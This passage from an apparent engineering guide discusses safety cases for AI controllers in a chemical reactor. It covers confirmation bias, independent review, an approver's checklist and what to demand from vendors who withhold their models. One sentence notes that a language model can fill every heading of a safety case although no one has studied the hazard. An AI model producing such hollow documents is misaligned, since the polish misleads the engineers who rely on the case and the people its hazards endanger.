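The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway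 because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open. Engineers at a plant where a learned controller has run for four years without trouble could easily make the same assumption.

Readers can share the bias. The published formulas for the delivery vehicle swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first check, read literally, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the team ran the right checks, but a reviewer who expects the formulas to be correct could easily miss the mistake.

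The usual remedies make someone responsible for finding faults. A separate team can write the tests and keep them from the developers, as in AMLAS-RL. Engineers can also record beside each claim what would disprove it and how they looked for that evidence. For claim 2c, the evidence would be a dangerous state in which the monitor gives no warning, and engineers would look first at the stalled reaction. Leveson prefers analysis that sets out to find how a system could be unsafe. Independent reviewers help only if they have time and access to the data, and the plant can still choose reviewers who tend to agree with it.

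A polished safety case is becoming weaker evidence of careful work, because a language model can fill in every heading even if no one has studied the hazard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to help generate safety cases.

For the example reactor, using both is probably best. The trip, the valves and their separation from the controller should comply with the standards, which are based on decades of experience with such equipment. The learned controller needs its own argument, which should depend on the trip and the fallback as far as possible.

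### Questions for the approver

| Question | Answers that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| In which conditions may the component run, and what switches it out elsewhere? | There is no written operating envelope, or operators have to remember to switch it out |
| Could a simpler device do the job? | Nobody has compared one |
| What is the worst output it can give, and what limits the harm? | "The model wouldn't do that" |
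| Which sensors, cards and networks does it share with the trip? | Nobody has traced the inputs |
| How many separate events of each hazard did the tests include? | One pooled score, or no events for a hazard that the claim covers |
| Has the fallback taken over from a bad state? | Engineers tested it only in steady production |
| Which claim is the weakest? | "None of them" |
| Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what did they find? | Only the developers reviewed it, or the reviewers found nothing at all |
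| Is the tested version the one that will run? | The supplier can update it without asking |
| What result would make you withdraw it? | Nobody has set one |

Withholding full approval does not have to end the project. An approver can refuse direct control of the coolant valve but allow advisory mode, or permit the controller for product A only.

### When a vendor will not disclose the model

Suppliers often treat their models as trade secrets. CISA advises plants to use the contract to require suppliers to disclose what the AI features do, where they host the models, which software the models contain and how they use the plant's data. The supplier should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action.

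EU law will help some buyers. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must provide technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so buyers should check the terms for this exclusion before they sign.

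A plant can assess a controller without seeing its internal parameters, since the most useful evidence comes from how it behaves. In place of the model itself, the reactor's owners should demand:

- a fixed version that runs on site without an internet connection, and permission to test it with frozen, missing and false inputs
- the range of every input in the training data, and any start-ups or faults that the supplier removed
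- test results by condition, for every version that the supplier trained
- a list of known failures, and notice of new ones within an agreed time
- no updates without the plant's approval, and the right to keep the old version
- full logs that the plant may show to regulators and accident investigators
- a way to disable the AI features that works without the supplier's help

If the supplier refuses these too, engineers have to assume that the component could give any output at any time. They can then approve it only where every permitted output is safe. On the reactor, the plant's own PLC would have to limit set points to between 100 and 115 °C, and the component could not control the coolant valve directly.
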